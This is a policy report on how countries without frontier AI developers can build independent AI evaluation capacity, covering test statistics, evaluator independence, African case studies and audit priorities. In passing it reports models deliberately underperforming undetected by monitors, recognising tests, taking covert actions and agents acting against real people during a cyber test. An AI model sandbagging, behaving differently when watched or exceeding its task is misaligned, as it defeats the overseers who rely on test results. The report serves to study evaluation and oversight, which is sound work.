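# How smaller states can build independent capacity to evaluate AI

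## What evaluating AI involves and where smaller states stand

Most countries use AI models that foreign companies built. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, come mostly from the United States and China. Other governments have to decide whether their hospitals, schools and ministries should use these models, and what rules to set for everyone else. To make these decisions, they need evidence about what a model can do and how it behaves. Most of it comes from the developer, the company that trains the model and decides who may use or inspect it.

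Developers usually present this evidence in a system card, a long document published with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics ranging from refusal rates to skill at cyberattacks. It includes results from outside testers and some findings that are unflattering to the company. But OpenAI itself designed, ran and scored most of the tests, some of them on data that nobody else has. One comparison uses more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal coding work. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health questions because the original test was misconfigured. A government without its own testers would have had to take both the original and the revised scores on trust.

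Outside testers sometimes find problems that the developer then fixes, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, tested an early variant of the model with one layer of protection switched off, and the variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. Variants with all safeguards on had refused such requests all along, so the gap was in a single layer. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request.

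### The steps of an evaluation

AI evaluation means testing a model or system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and what risks it carries. A new evaluator will probably start with automated evaluations, which the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines as tests with repeatable methods, in which no person directly judges each answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of state-backed testing bodies, describes the steps of automated evaluation in order in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

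Suppose a country's cybersecurity agency worries that a model could help a novice find flaws in the software that runs the country's water plants. To test this, the agency has to turn the worry into a measurable task, such as finding one planted flaw in a short program. In the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute INESIA advises evaluators with little time or money to start by asking who will use the result and which results would change what they do next. If the agency plans to restrict the model whatever the score, it doesn't need to run the test.

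The agency then needs tasks. It might write 100 small programs with one flaw in each, or borrow a benchmark, a ready-made set of tasks that others have published. Borrowing is cheaper but carries two risks. The benchmark may be so easy that current models all score near the top, and its questions may have appeared in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores. Keeping questions or answers private reduces the second risk.

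When the agency then runs the model, many small choices affect the score, including how long the model may reason, whether its safeguards are on, and which company's servers host it, since two hosts can serve the same model with materially different abilities. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record these choices. The agency also needs to contain the model during testing. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes how AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a cyber test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing only after it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and rethought the design of the tests.

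Scoring is simple in this example because a short script can check whether the model named the right flaw. Essays and advice are harder to score. Evaluators often have a second language model grade them, and then need to compare a sample of its grades with grades given by people.

The last step is interpreting the results. Evaluators first read through what the model did, because it may have found the answers online instead of working them out. They then analyse the statistics, which support weaker conclusions than many readers of a league table assume.

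Suppose the model solves 50 of the 100 tasks. A different 100 tasks of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 40% to 60%.

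Suppose a second model solves 55. Because both scores are uncertain, the interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 points in favour of the first model to 19 points in favour of the second, so the agency cannot tell which is better. Even if the second model really were five points better, a test of this size would detect the difference only about one time in nine. To detect it four times in five, the agency would need around 1,600 tasks for each model. It could use fewer by giving both models the same tasks, since a hard task tends to be hard for both. Repeated attempts at the same hundred tasks also help a little, but they cannot make up for a narrow choice of tasks.

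The score becomes more uncertain if the agency adjusts its prompts to get the best out of the model, as it usually should, because it then has to adjust them on one group of tasks and report the score on another. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final score, but adds that the number of tasks kept matters more than the percentage. With 100 tasks, the agency would keep perhaps 25, and a score of about 50% on 25 tasks has an interval from roughly 30% to 70%.

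Small tests can still answer coarse questions cheaply. With all 100 tasks in the final score, the agency could usually distinguish a model that solves 40% from one that solves 60%. It should not use so small a test to rank models that perform similarly.

### What a test can miss

Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and a test measures only what the evaluator managed to elicit. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator asked badly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured one skill across many models and found that questions that elicited it from one model could produce near-chance results on another. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without the company's monitors noticing when researchers told it to. This doesn't show that the model underperforms unprompted,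 but it makes a low score on a dangerous skill less reassuring.

Models' ability to tell tests from ordinary use is a second problem. Li and colleagues showed 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families they compared.

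That experiment shows what models can recognise when asked. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, looked at what GPT-6 Astra brought up unprompted. According to OpenAI, the model's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Apollo, which had three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's summary, that the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed still more signs of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked on the test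 so often.

It is much less clear how far this recognition changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), an experiment in which language models controlled simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. Yet the researchers found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct answer, but followed the hazardous instruction anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing such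 thoughts changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites evidence that what a model learned about tests in training can make it behave more safely when tested, even when it doesn't mention the test.

Researchers have had some success in making a model behave during a test as it does with real users by adjusting its internal activations. A government with black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs and read outputs, cannot do this. It can report how often the model mentioned the test, as NAAIMES recommends, and favour tests whose results depend less on whether the model recognises them. For example, a model that finds 50 planted flaws has shown that it can find them even if it recognised the test, provided it did not cheat. Refusing 50 harmful requests is weaker evidence of how a model would treat real users, since it may have refused only because it recognised the test.

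### Two families of institution

National AI institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI. Many call themselves AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute, which describes itself as the first, is a directorate of a government ministry, with over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. It has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The United States, Japan, Canada and Singapore soon created their own institutes. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists three main functions for such bodies: evaluating systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. Most can advise but not compel, though the European Union's AI Office can also demand information from developers and impose sanctions.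 NAAIMES, founded in November 2024 and here called the International Network, links the European Union with institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members have run some tests jointly.

Technology assessment offices study the likely effects of technologies on behalf of a parliament, a government or the public. The United States Congress created the first in 1972, and European parliaments later set up their own because members wanted balanced and independent information on scientific questions. The European offices' network, EPTA, dates from 1990. Some of its members are standing committees of parliament, such as Finland's Committee for the Future. Others are units within a parliament's administration, or separate institutions with a formal mandate to advise it. A 2016 membership list includes offices in Denmark,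 Norway, Switzerland, Austria and Greece, and offices serving the regional parliaments of Flanders and Catalonia.

These offices seldom test products. They write studies, which take experts and time but rarely require a manufacturer's permission and don't require secure computing facilities for dangerous experiments. Their history therefore offers little guidance on how to get access to a frontier model or run one safely, but more on how a small expert body survives among politicians, including questions of mandate, board, funding and political protection. The oldest national AI institute is three years old, and Singapore is the only country in the International Network with fewer than 20 million people. By contrast, several assessment offices have served countries of five to ten million people for decades, through many changes of government, although some offices have closed.

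### What a smaller state is, and what it lacks

A smaller state is a country that hosts no developer of frontier models, whatever its population. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same criterion, which is whether any developer headquartered in the country has trained a model at or above the frontier. It follows Californian law in setting the frontier at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. France and Canada are its borderline cases, since France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models but fell below the threshold on estimates from July 2026. The paper also requires its "middle powers" to have some influence as markets or rule-makers. The definition of a smaller state has no such requirement, so it includes even a country of one million people that no developer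 considers.

The definition also includes the United Kingdom, Germany, Canada and Korea, which most readers won't think of as smaller states. These countries have between about 40 and 85 million people, large research universities and large public budgets. Google DeepMind is based in London, although its parent company is American. Much of the evidence on national AI institutes comes from countries of this size, so its lessons need scaling down for smaller countries. Relative to population, a British institute with 100 technical evaluators would be equivalent to one with about eight in Norway or two in Estonia.

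Evaluating a model takes as much work in a small state as in a large one. Detecting a five-point difference between two models requires as many tasks in Tallinn as in London, and running the models costs as much. Even established testers are short of money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators facing soaring computing costs and getting less time with each model before release. Specialists are even scarcer. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that public institutes compete for engineers with generously funded companies, and that the British institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near potential hires. A team of eight can lose a whole line of testing if two people resign.

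Bargaining power is harder for smaller states to get. Schwab and colleagues write that these states govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax". Of the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, only the European Union places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate. Elsewhere, a government that wants more than an ordinary customer gets has to ask the developer for it, and a small market gives the developer little commercial reason to agree.

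Finally, smaller states are short of reviewers who have no ties to the people they review. The official who buys an AI system, the scientist who tests it and the professor who reviews the test may well have studied in the same department, and any of them may later work for the developer's local partner. Even without corruption, reluctance to embarrass a colleague can be enough to soften a finding. Independence, meaning roughly the freedom to choose tests and publish results without permission from a developer or ministry, is easier to keep when reviewers don't know the people involved. A country with only a handful of specialists may have to look for such reviewers abroad.

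## What makes an evaluator independent

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) sets three necessary conditions for independence, so an evaluator that may publish whatever it likes is still not independent if it cannot run the tests it wants. Evaluators need free judgement, which means choosing methods, interpreting results and reporting them without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They also need the practical ability to run and repeat tests. Finally, they need continuity, meaning an institution that will still exist to test the next model.

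An evaluator can have some elements of independence without the others. Kenyan researchers at Qhala published a critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical test questions. They objected that it relied on expert opinion over stronger evidence and neglected tropical diseases, and they proposed an alternative built on clinical guidelines. Nobody constrained their judgement, but they ran no model, and carrying out their proposal would take resources they didn't control. In a 2025 joint testing exercise, the European Union's AI Office was able to run cybersecurity tests but didn't control the methods, because other institutes had designed the framework. Kenya's national AI institute has continuity, with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no public record shows that it has dedicated computing power.

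### Who decides and who supplies

To work out why an evaluator falls short, Adan and colleagues examine four things: power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power over an evaluation can be divided into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to test it and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that a test needs. An evaluator can have a great deal of one and none of the other.

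Design authority comes in degrees. Suppose a foreign institute invites a small country to add local questions to its test. The country contributes content, but the foreign institute still decides what counts as a harmful answer and which program scores the answers. Adan and colleagues call the country's share content authority and the institute's framework authority.

Access covers the terms on which others supply resources, such as who is eligible, how long the supply lasts and whether the supplier can withdraw it. It also covers whether the evaluator runs the model itself or works from outputs someone else produced. Adequacy means that a test is rigorous enough and fits the setting it is supposed to inform. A carefully translated English benchmark can be rigorous and still cover the wrong risks. Independence is the outcome, and it depends on whether evaluators can pick their targets without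 a provider's approval, publish freely, keep testing across model releases, and probe a model hard without risking their access.

Combining the two kinds of authority gives four configurations. In extractive collaboration, others control the infrastructure and most or all of the design, while the local partner contributes data, labour or a few tasks. In dependent innovation, the evaluator designs the test but cannot run or sustain it without resources that others control. In execution without design, the reverse case, the evaluator runs tests that others designed. In constrained independence, the evaluator holds design authority and at least part of the infrastructure authority, but lacks the resources to expand or sustain its work.

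These situations can all look like a shortage of money, but they need different remedies. An evaluator that designs good tests but relies on revocable credits needs firmer and longer access terms. One that only labels other people's data would gain little from more computing power on the same terms, because it has no say in what is tested.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to African projects from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. They searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories, found more than 200 candidate sources, read 47 closely and kept 12 projects. A project qualified if it evaluated something identifiable, concerned African languages, institutions, users or settings, and had enough public documentation to be judged on at least two of the four dimensions. Three researchers coded every project separately,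 then discussed disagreements until they agreed. Where a project had run an evaluation with African evaluators, the researchers graded those evaluators' independence as none, minimal, partial or high.

Two of the twelve projects, Qhala's critique and a Rwandan review of AI in universities, ran no models. Two more were international joint tests in which Kenya's institute took part, with no documented independence in one and minimal independence in the other. These are the remaining eight:

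| Project | What it tested | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona fetal ultrasound study | An image model on scans from five African countries | External | External | Not assessed |
| Georgia Tech medical audit | Cultural bias in medical language models | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages | African-led | External | Partial |
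| AfroBench | 15 tasks across 64 African languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 African languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Its own small language model on six tasks | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets in five Southern African languages | African-led | African-led | High |

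Teams with design authority alone were at most partially independent. Sunbird and SAfriSenti were the only teams with both kinds of authority and the only ones to reach a high level of independence.

Uhura is an example of partial independence. For Uhura, Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, translated two English benchmarks and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' online services. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published independently, but it saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have stopped the work by ending the team's access.

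Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for the processors on which it trained and tested its own speech models. The study needed only about 20 hours of processor time. SAfriSenti, a project at South African universities, had no outside funding. It used university computers and paid cloud services, and relied on volunteers to label tweets.

The link between infrastructure and independence is weaker evidence than it looks. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that it is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They argue that the cases still add the finding about design authority alone, but their grading rules nearly guarantee that finding too. A project gets the partial grade if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that others can withdraw, and the high grade only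 if it also controls execution. A team without its own infrastructure could therefore hardly have scored high.

Sunbird also benefits from how grants are coded. A philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own infrastructure because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. Company credits are supposed to count as partial control. Lelapa AI, which used Microsoft credits, was coded partial, but Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which also used credits, were coded external. The likely reason is that Lelapa's credits paid for processors on which it ran its own model. Sunbird's work can continue after its grant ends only if a funder pays again. All twelve projects ran on time-limited resources, so even the two with high grades did not clearly meet the study's own condition of continuity.

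The cases are better evidence that one of the two kinds of authority often exists without the other, and that a lack of hardware isn't always the reason. The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria collected the scans, and ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions became co-authors, but the design and analysis were done in Spain.

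The two highly independent teams also tested models they could run themselves, so no developer could revoke their access. None of the twelve projects documented access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a proprietary one. A smaller state can therefore reach a high level of independence much more easily with open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, than with the closed frontier models its government may worry about most.

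### Standards for outside evaluators

AEF-1 sets out how an evaluator should behave in a particular test, which a framework for diagnosing dependence doesn't do. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party organisations that test AI, published the standard in December 2025 as a list of minimum operating conditions.

Under AEF-1, evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model and ideally access to its internals, along with enough time and computing power to explore. They control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. They must limit conflicts of interest, so anyone who holds shares in the company, or whose immediate family does, should not take part. They must also describe their methods openly while protecting sensitive information.

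SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published how it applies these conditions. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters and states in its report when its access was too limited. It sometimes takes money from companies to cover costs, but discloses this and never accepts payment that depends on the result. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable.

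Even a careful evaluator can leave a developer with considerable leverage. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR let the companies it assessed withdraw at any point. That option gives a company influence over an assessment even if it never threatens to leave. The companies could also redact non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without a note. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to give them notice, but did not ask for their approval.

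Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, sees larger gaps in AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). In his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but doesn't expressly bar competitors from controlling them. It also allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it doesn't address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back after a harsh report.

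In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) adds that the forum's twelve members are closely tied to the AI industry through shared donors and people who move between the two. These ties don't prove that anyone softened a finding, but a smaller state should take the objection seriously because its few specialists may have similar ties to each other and to the companies that hire them.

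In September 2026, about two months before Bak-Coleman's criticism, the AI Evaluator Forum addressed some conflicts of interest in an open letter about evaluators who work inside a developer, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It calls for evaluators that frontier companies neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends further protections in the contract. It warns that a developer with too much control over the evaluator's access, notes or records can undermine the assessment. It also suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to the company, though rotation is hard for a country with only eight testers.

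AEF-1 also assumes that the evaluator already has resources to work with. Adan and colleagues found eight evaluations with an African evaluator, and none documented all of AEF-1's conditions. They think few academic evaluations anywhere would pass, and the standard was meant for outside tests of companies' systems, so the result isn't damning. But it means that a new national body can't become independent just by adopting AEF-1.

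### Building independence into the system

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would protect the evaluator by separating the institutions around it. Their subject is the independent verification organisation, a licensed expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. They propose four principles:

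- Findings are evidence. Regulators, courts and buyers decide what to do about them.
- Lawmakers and standards bodies write the rules but don't carry out the evaluations.
- Evaluators don't police themselves. A separate body licenses them and reviews their work.
- Companies pay for evaluations but don't control them. Their money goes into a common fund, and its administrator chooses and pays the evaluator.

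Several rules support these principles. If a company refuses to hand over information, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If the information still doesn't arrive, the evaluator can report that the evidence was insufficient, so the company gains nothing by holding it back. Evaluators may not sell advice to the companies they assess. Every evaluation ends with a public statement of its scope, result and limits, while confidential details go only to the company and the authorities that need them.

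Some American states have begun to legislate for independent evaluation. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official designation as verifiers, but it doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois went further in July with a law that, from 2028, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by financially independent auditors.

A smaller state could not copy the whole scheme. Besides evaluators, it needs a licensing body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator and a body that certifies individual staff, and Kalkar and colleagues note that many of these don't yet exist anywhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes putting accreditation and funding in one organisation, which would be easier to staff but would give that organisation a lot of power over evaluators.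 Either way, a state needs legal power over developers to make them pay, and most smaller states lack it. But a team of eight could adopt some of the other rules at almost no cost, such as refusing consulting work, publishing the limits of every test and treating "insufficient evidence" as a proper result.

### Independence from one's own government

The definition that Adan and colleagues use guards against pressure from developers and infrastructure suppliers, but it covers the evaluator's own government only where that government is the supplier. This gap matters little for a university team testing a commercial model, but a great deal for a national AI institute, because its host ministry may also buy AI systems, try to attract AI companies and hope for favourable results for both.

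The gap shows in the framework's extension to international joint tests, which treats each national institute as a single actor. Under this approach, an institute that designs and runs its own tests holds both kinds of authority, even if a minister could cancel the programme or block the report. Kalkar and colleagues come closer to addressing the problem by suggesting that it may be wise to shield the licensing body from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. They also call for more research on political conflicts of interest.

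Governments can also change what they want from evaluation. In May 2026 NIST, the American government's standards agency, renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and focused it on innovation and adoption. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium Seeks New Members*, the group will both help build a system for evaluating AI and promote the use of American AI. It may do both jobs honestly, but a foreign government reading its evaluations of American models would have reason to ask which job took priority.

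A national evaluator is independent to the extent that no developer, ministry, funder or foreign partner can dictate its tests, change or suppress its findings, or stop it from repeating or continuing its work.

Each of these parties has a different kind of power over the evaluator. A developer can refuse or withdraw access to its model, or attach conditions to that access. A ministry may control the evaluator's mandate, senior appointments and permission to publish. A funder decides how long the work can last. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for evaluators as unpredictable and insufficient. A foreign partner, such as another country's institute or university, may own the testing platform, set the scoring rules or do the analysis. The African hospitals in the Barcelona study depended on a foreign partner in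 this way.

One party can play several of these roles, and freedom from one says little about the others.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a parliament gives an evaluation office six years of funding and a guaranteed right to publish, but the office tests a frontier model through access that the developer can revoke. The office would earn only the partial grade on Adan and colleagues' scale, because it doesn't control access to the model.

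That grade doesn't show that the office can report independently on a test it has already run but can't promise on its own authority to repeat the test on the next version. The office may therefore soften this year's report to protect next year's access. It can reduce this risk by getting the access terms in writing, publishing them and announcing in advance that it will report any withdrawal of access. These steps make retaliation more visible but don't restore access.

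A university team that tests a model using free credits from its developer depends on that company for both funding and access, and the company can end both with a single decision. This is true even if no ministry reads the team's drafts and academic freedom protects its judgement. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published terms of the access programmes that the African projects had used. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial programmes published its rules on what researchers may publish. The team would be safer with credits from a company that has no stake in the model. A harsh result would then not offend the company paying for the work, though the work would still stop when the credits ran out.

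A ministry unit with excellent access but no right to publish is harder to classify. It may have skilled staff, its own computers, a secure budget and frontier models to test before release. If the unit and its ministry count as one organisation, it could even satisfy the original definition, since no developer or outside supplier silences it. Yet parliament and the public can't check what it found, or even whether it agreed when the minister announces that a model is safe. It can be a valuable adviser to the minister, but nobody outside the ministry can rely on it as an independent evaluator.

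An independent evaluator can keep some details secret, because a full report on a dangerous skill could teach that skill. SecureBio withholds hazardous material and states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian ministry that hosts the country's AI institute, advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks or opportunities it covers and in which contexts its results apply. A ministry unit could usually publish that much even when the details must stay secret. The unit keeps most of its independence if it decides what to withhold under a written rule and tells readers when it has withheld something, but not if the minister decides case by case.

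## What a smaller state should evaluate

A team of eight can run only a few tests, so it has to choose which are worth running. It could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, test how a model behaves in the country's own languages and institutions, or examine a finished system that already affects people, such as software that ranks patients by urgency. Other organisations already cover some of these areas far better than they cover the rest.

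### Three objects of evaluation

Tests for dangerous capabilities show what a model could help a determined user do, or could do by itself. Developers and some large public institutes already run such tests, and a team of eight would add little by repeating their work. Britain's AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 leading models by the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas it covers, including cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI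 has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Tests of local behaviour show whether a model that does well in English, for American users, also does well for the country's own people. A model might write the national language fluently but explain a state benefit using another country's rules. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe three Indian audits of commercial face and speech recognition services. All three found that services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices. Benchmarks exist mostly in English and a few other large languages, so a system can pass every test its auditor has and still work badly for its users. Some university groups, such as the teams behind the African benchmarks AfroBench and IrokoBench, are building tests for other languages, but many languages have no such group.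 Automatic graders can also make mistakes in smaller languages.

An audit of a finished system shows what happens to the people it scores or advises. The system includes the model, which is often not a language model, as well as the data, the threshold for an alert and the staff who respond. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work with Eticas, an organisation that conducts such audits, describe one from 2019–2020 of software that gave risk scores to 3.9 million children in a Latin American country. The software's stated purpose was to find children whose rights were in danger. It predicted which children would enter a protection programme that separated them from their families, because the designers had found this the easiest of five possible outcomes to predict. Children whom the state had never noticed could therefore score low no matter how badly they were treated.

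The headline accuracy figure was also misleading. The model scored 0.94 for ranking separated children above the others, on the same measure that Li and colleagues used for test transcripts. But only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated. The system flagged the top 5% of scores, which included 73% of the separated children. Out of 10,000 children, it would flag about 500, including 22 of the 30 who were separated, so only about one flagged child in 23 would be from that group. That might be acceptable for deciding whom to offer help, but a caseworker who had heard only the 0.94 figure would trust the list too much.

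Another Eticas audit examined Robot Laura, which alerts Brazilian hospitals when it predicts that a patient is deteriorating. Using 2,874 records from one hospital, the auditors found that among patients aged 18 to 39, its predictions of deterioration were right 67.9% of the time for men and 39.3% for women. It also missed deterioration disproportionately often in women of that age. Testing the model's general abilities would not have revealed these disparities.

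Few organisations do this work outside rich countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, while researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. But a government has power over public-sector systems that it lacks over a frontier developer, because it often owns the data and signs the contract. It can therefore give its evaluator a right to inspect. Amnesty International had no such right when it tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana. It was refused access and could publish only its methods and its human rights findings.

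### Leicht's case for working on deployment

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, a January 2026 essay, argues that countries without frontier developers should stop trying to steer frontier development. He is writing to AI safety advocates who campaign in these countries for laws and treaties, but his argument also bears on a national evaluator that hopes to change how companies build their models. It runs as follows:

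1. Frontier development happens in the United States and China, so anyone who wants to make it safer from elsewhere has to influence those two countries.
2. Attempts to do so have achieved little. Leicht thinks the European Union's safety code for general-purpose models is well made, but he doubts that Brussels would enforce it once it became a real burden, because developers could call on the American government for help. He sees no way for United Nations "red lines" to bind a great power that objects.
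3. Such attempts will get harder. Foreign rules work best when mid-level officials settle them quietly, and political leaders now pay close attention to AI and to anyone who regulates American companies.
4. Trying is costly. Advocates have limited money and staff, and they lose influence at home if they ask a government to spend its scarce bargaining power on a global cause.
5. Work on deployment would do more good. Criminals may target rich populations with weak defences, and governments that can't easily tax foreign AI companies will struggle to support workers who lose their incomes to AI. Countries that feel threatened might also start conflicts or disrupt the supply of chips.

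He concludes that these countries should build defences against misuse and prepare their economies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) similarly argues that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that follows this advice will need to know whether imported models work in its language and whether the systems built on them treat people properly.

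The claim about leverage is persuasive for a single small state, and it fits the survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues. But an evaluator can influence a developer without leverage. SecureBio had no legal power over OpenAI when it reported the missing safeguard in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI fixed the problem. A small country with an unusually good test might have similar influence, provided a developer gave it access.

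The argument also does not settle whether a government should study frontier models to protect itself. One reason to do so is that defending against misuse requires some idea of what it will look like.

### Reasons to study frontier models anyway

Severe AI risks cross borders no matter who builds the model. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) discusses Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic at first gave the model to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. American agencies and the British institute also got access, but most governments did not, although their hospitals and banks run the same software. Cyberattacks already spread across borders through shared software.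 In 2017, a computer worm disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide.

Leicht would accept most of this, since he expects misuse to hit these countries early. Exposed countries may not each need their own test of the model, because a flaw in a common operating system is the same everywhere, and one good evaluation could serve many countries if the evaluators shared it. But a foreign institute is unlikely to know which hospitals in a particular country still run an old version of that system.

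Governments also plan badly for capabilities they don't understand. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, complains that the federal government lacks a detailed enough picture of what frontier models can do. Leicht's earlier essay *The Awareness Gap* makes a similar point. It recounts that when the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on AI chip imports, leaders in many of the affected countries barely reacted. It adds that visits from the heads of AI companies left many European policymakers more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch. A domestic expert with nothing to sell might be more convincing. Much of that expert's work could be reading other people's evaluations critically, which is far cheaper than running new ones.

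That only works if the evaluations are available. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that before its first trends report it shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Even Germany's government had no access to Mythos at first, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. In June 2026 it decided to found its own institute. According to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, the country will depend substantially on what foreign partners are willing to share until that institute is fully built.

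Partners do share some things. Britain published an evaluation of Mythos in April 2026, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain promised to work with France, Germany and Canada. But this depends on goodwill, which another government could withdraw.

A national testing team would only partly solve the problem, because it too needs access to the models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes an American export-control directive of June 2026 that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A foreign institute testing Fable 5 at the time would have had to stop, but it would have kept its staff, its test questions and any open-weight models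 it had downloaded, which is a reason to invest in those first.

### The systems already in use

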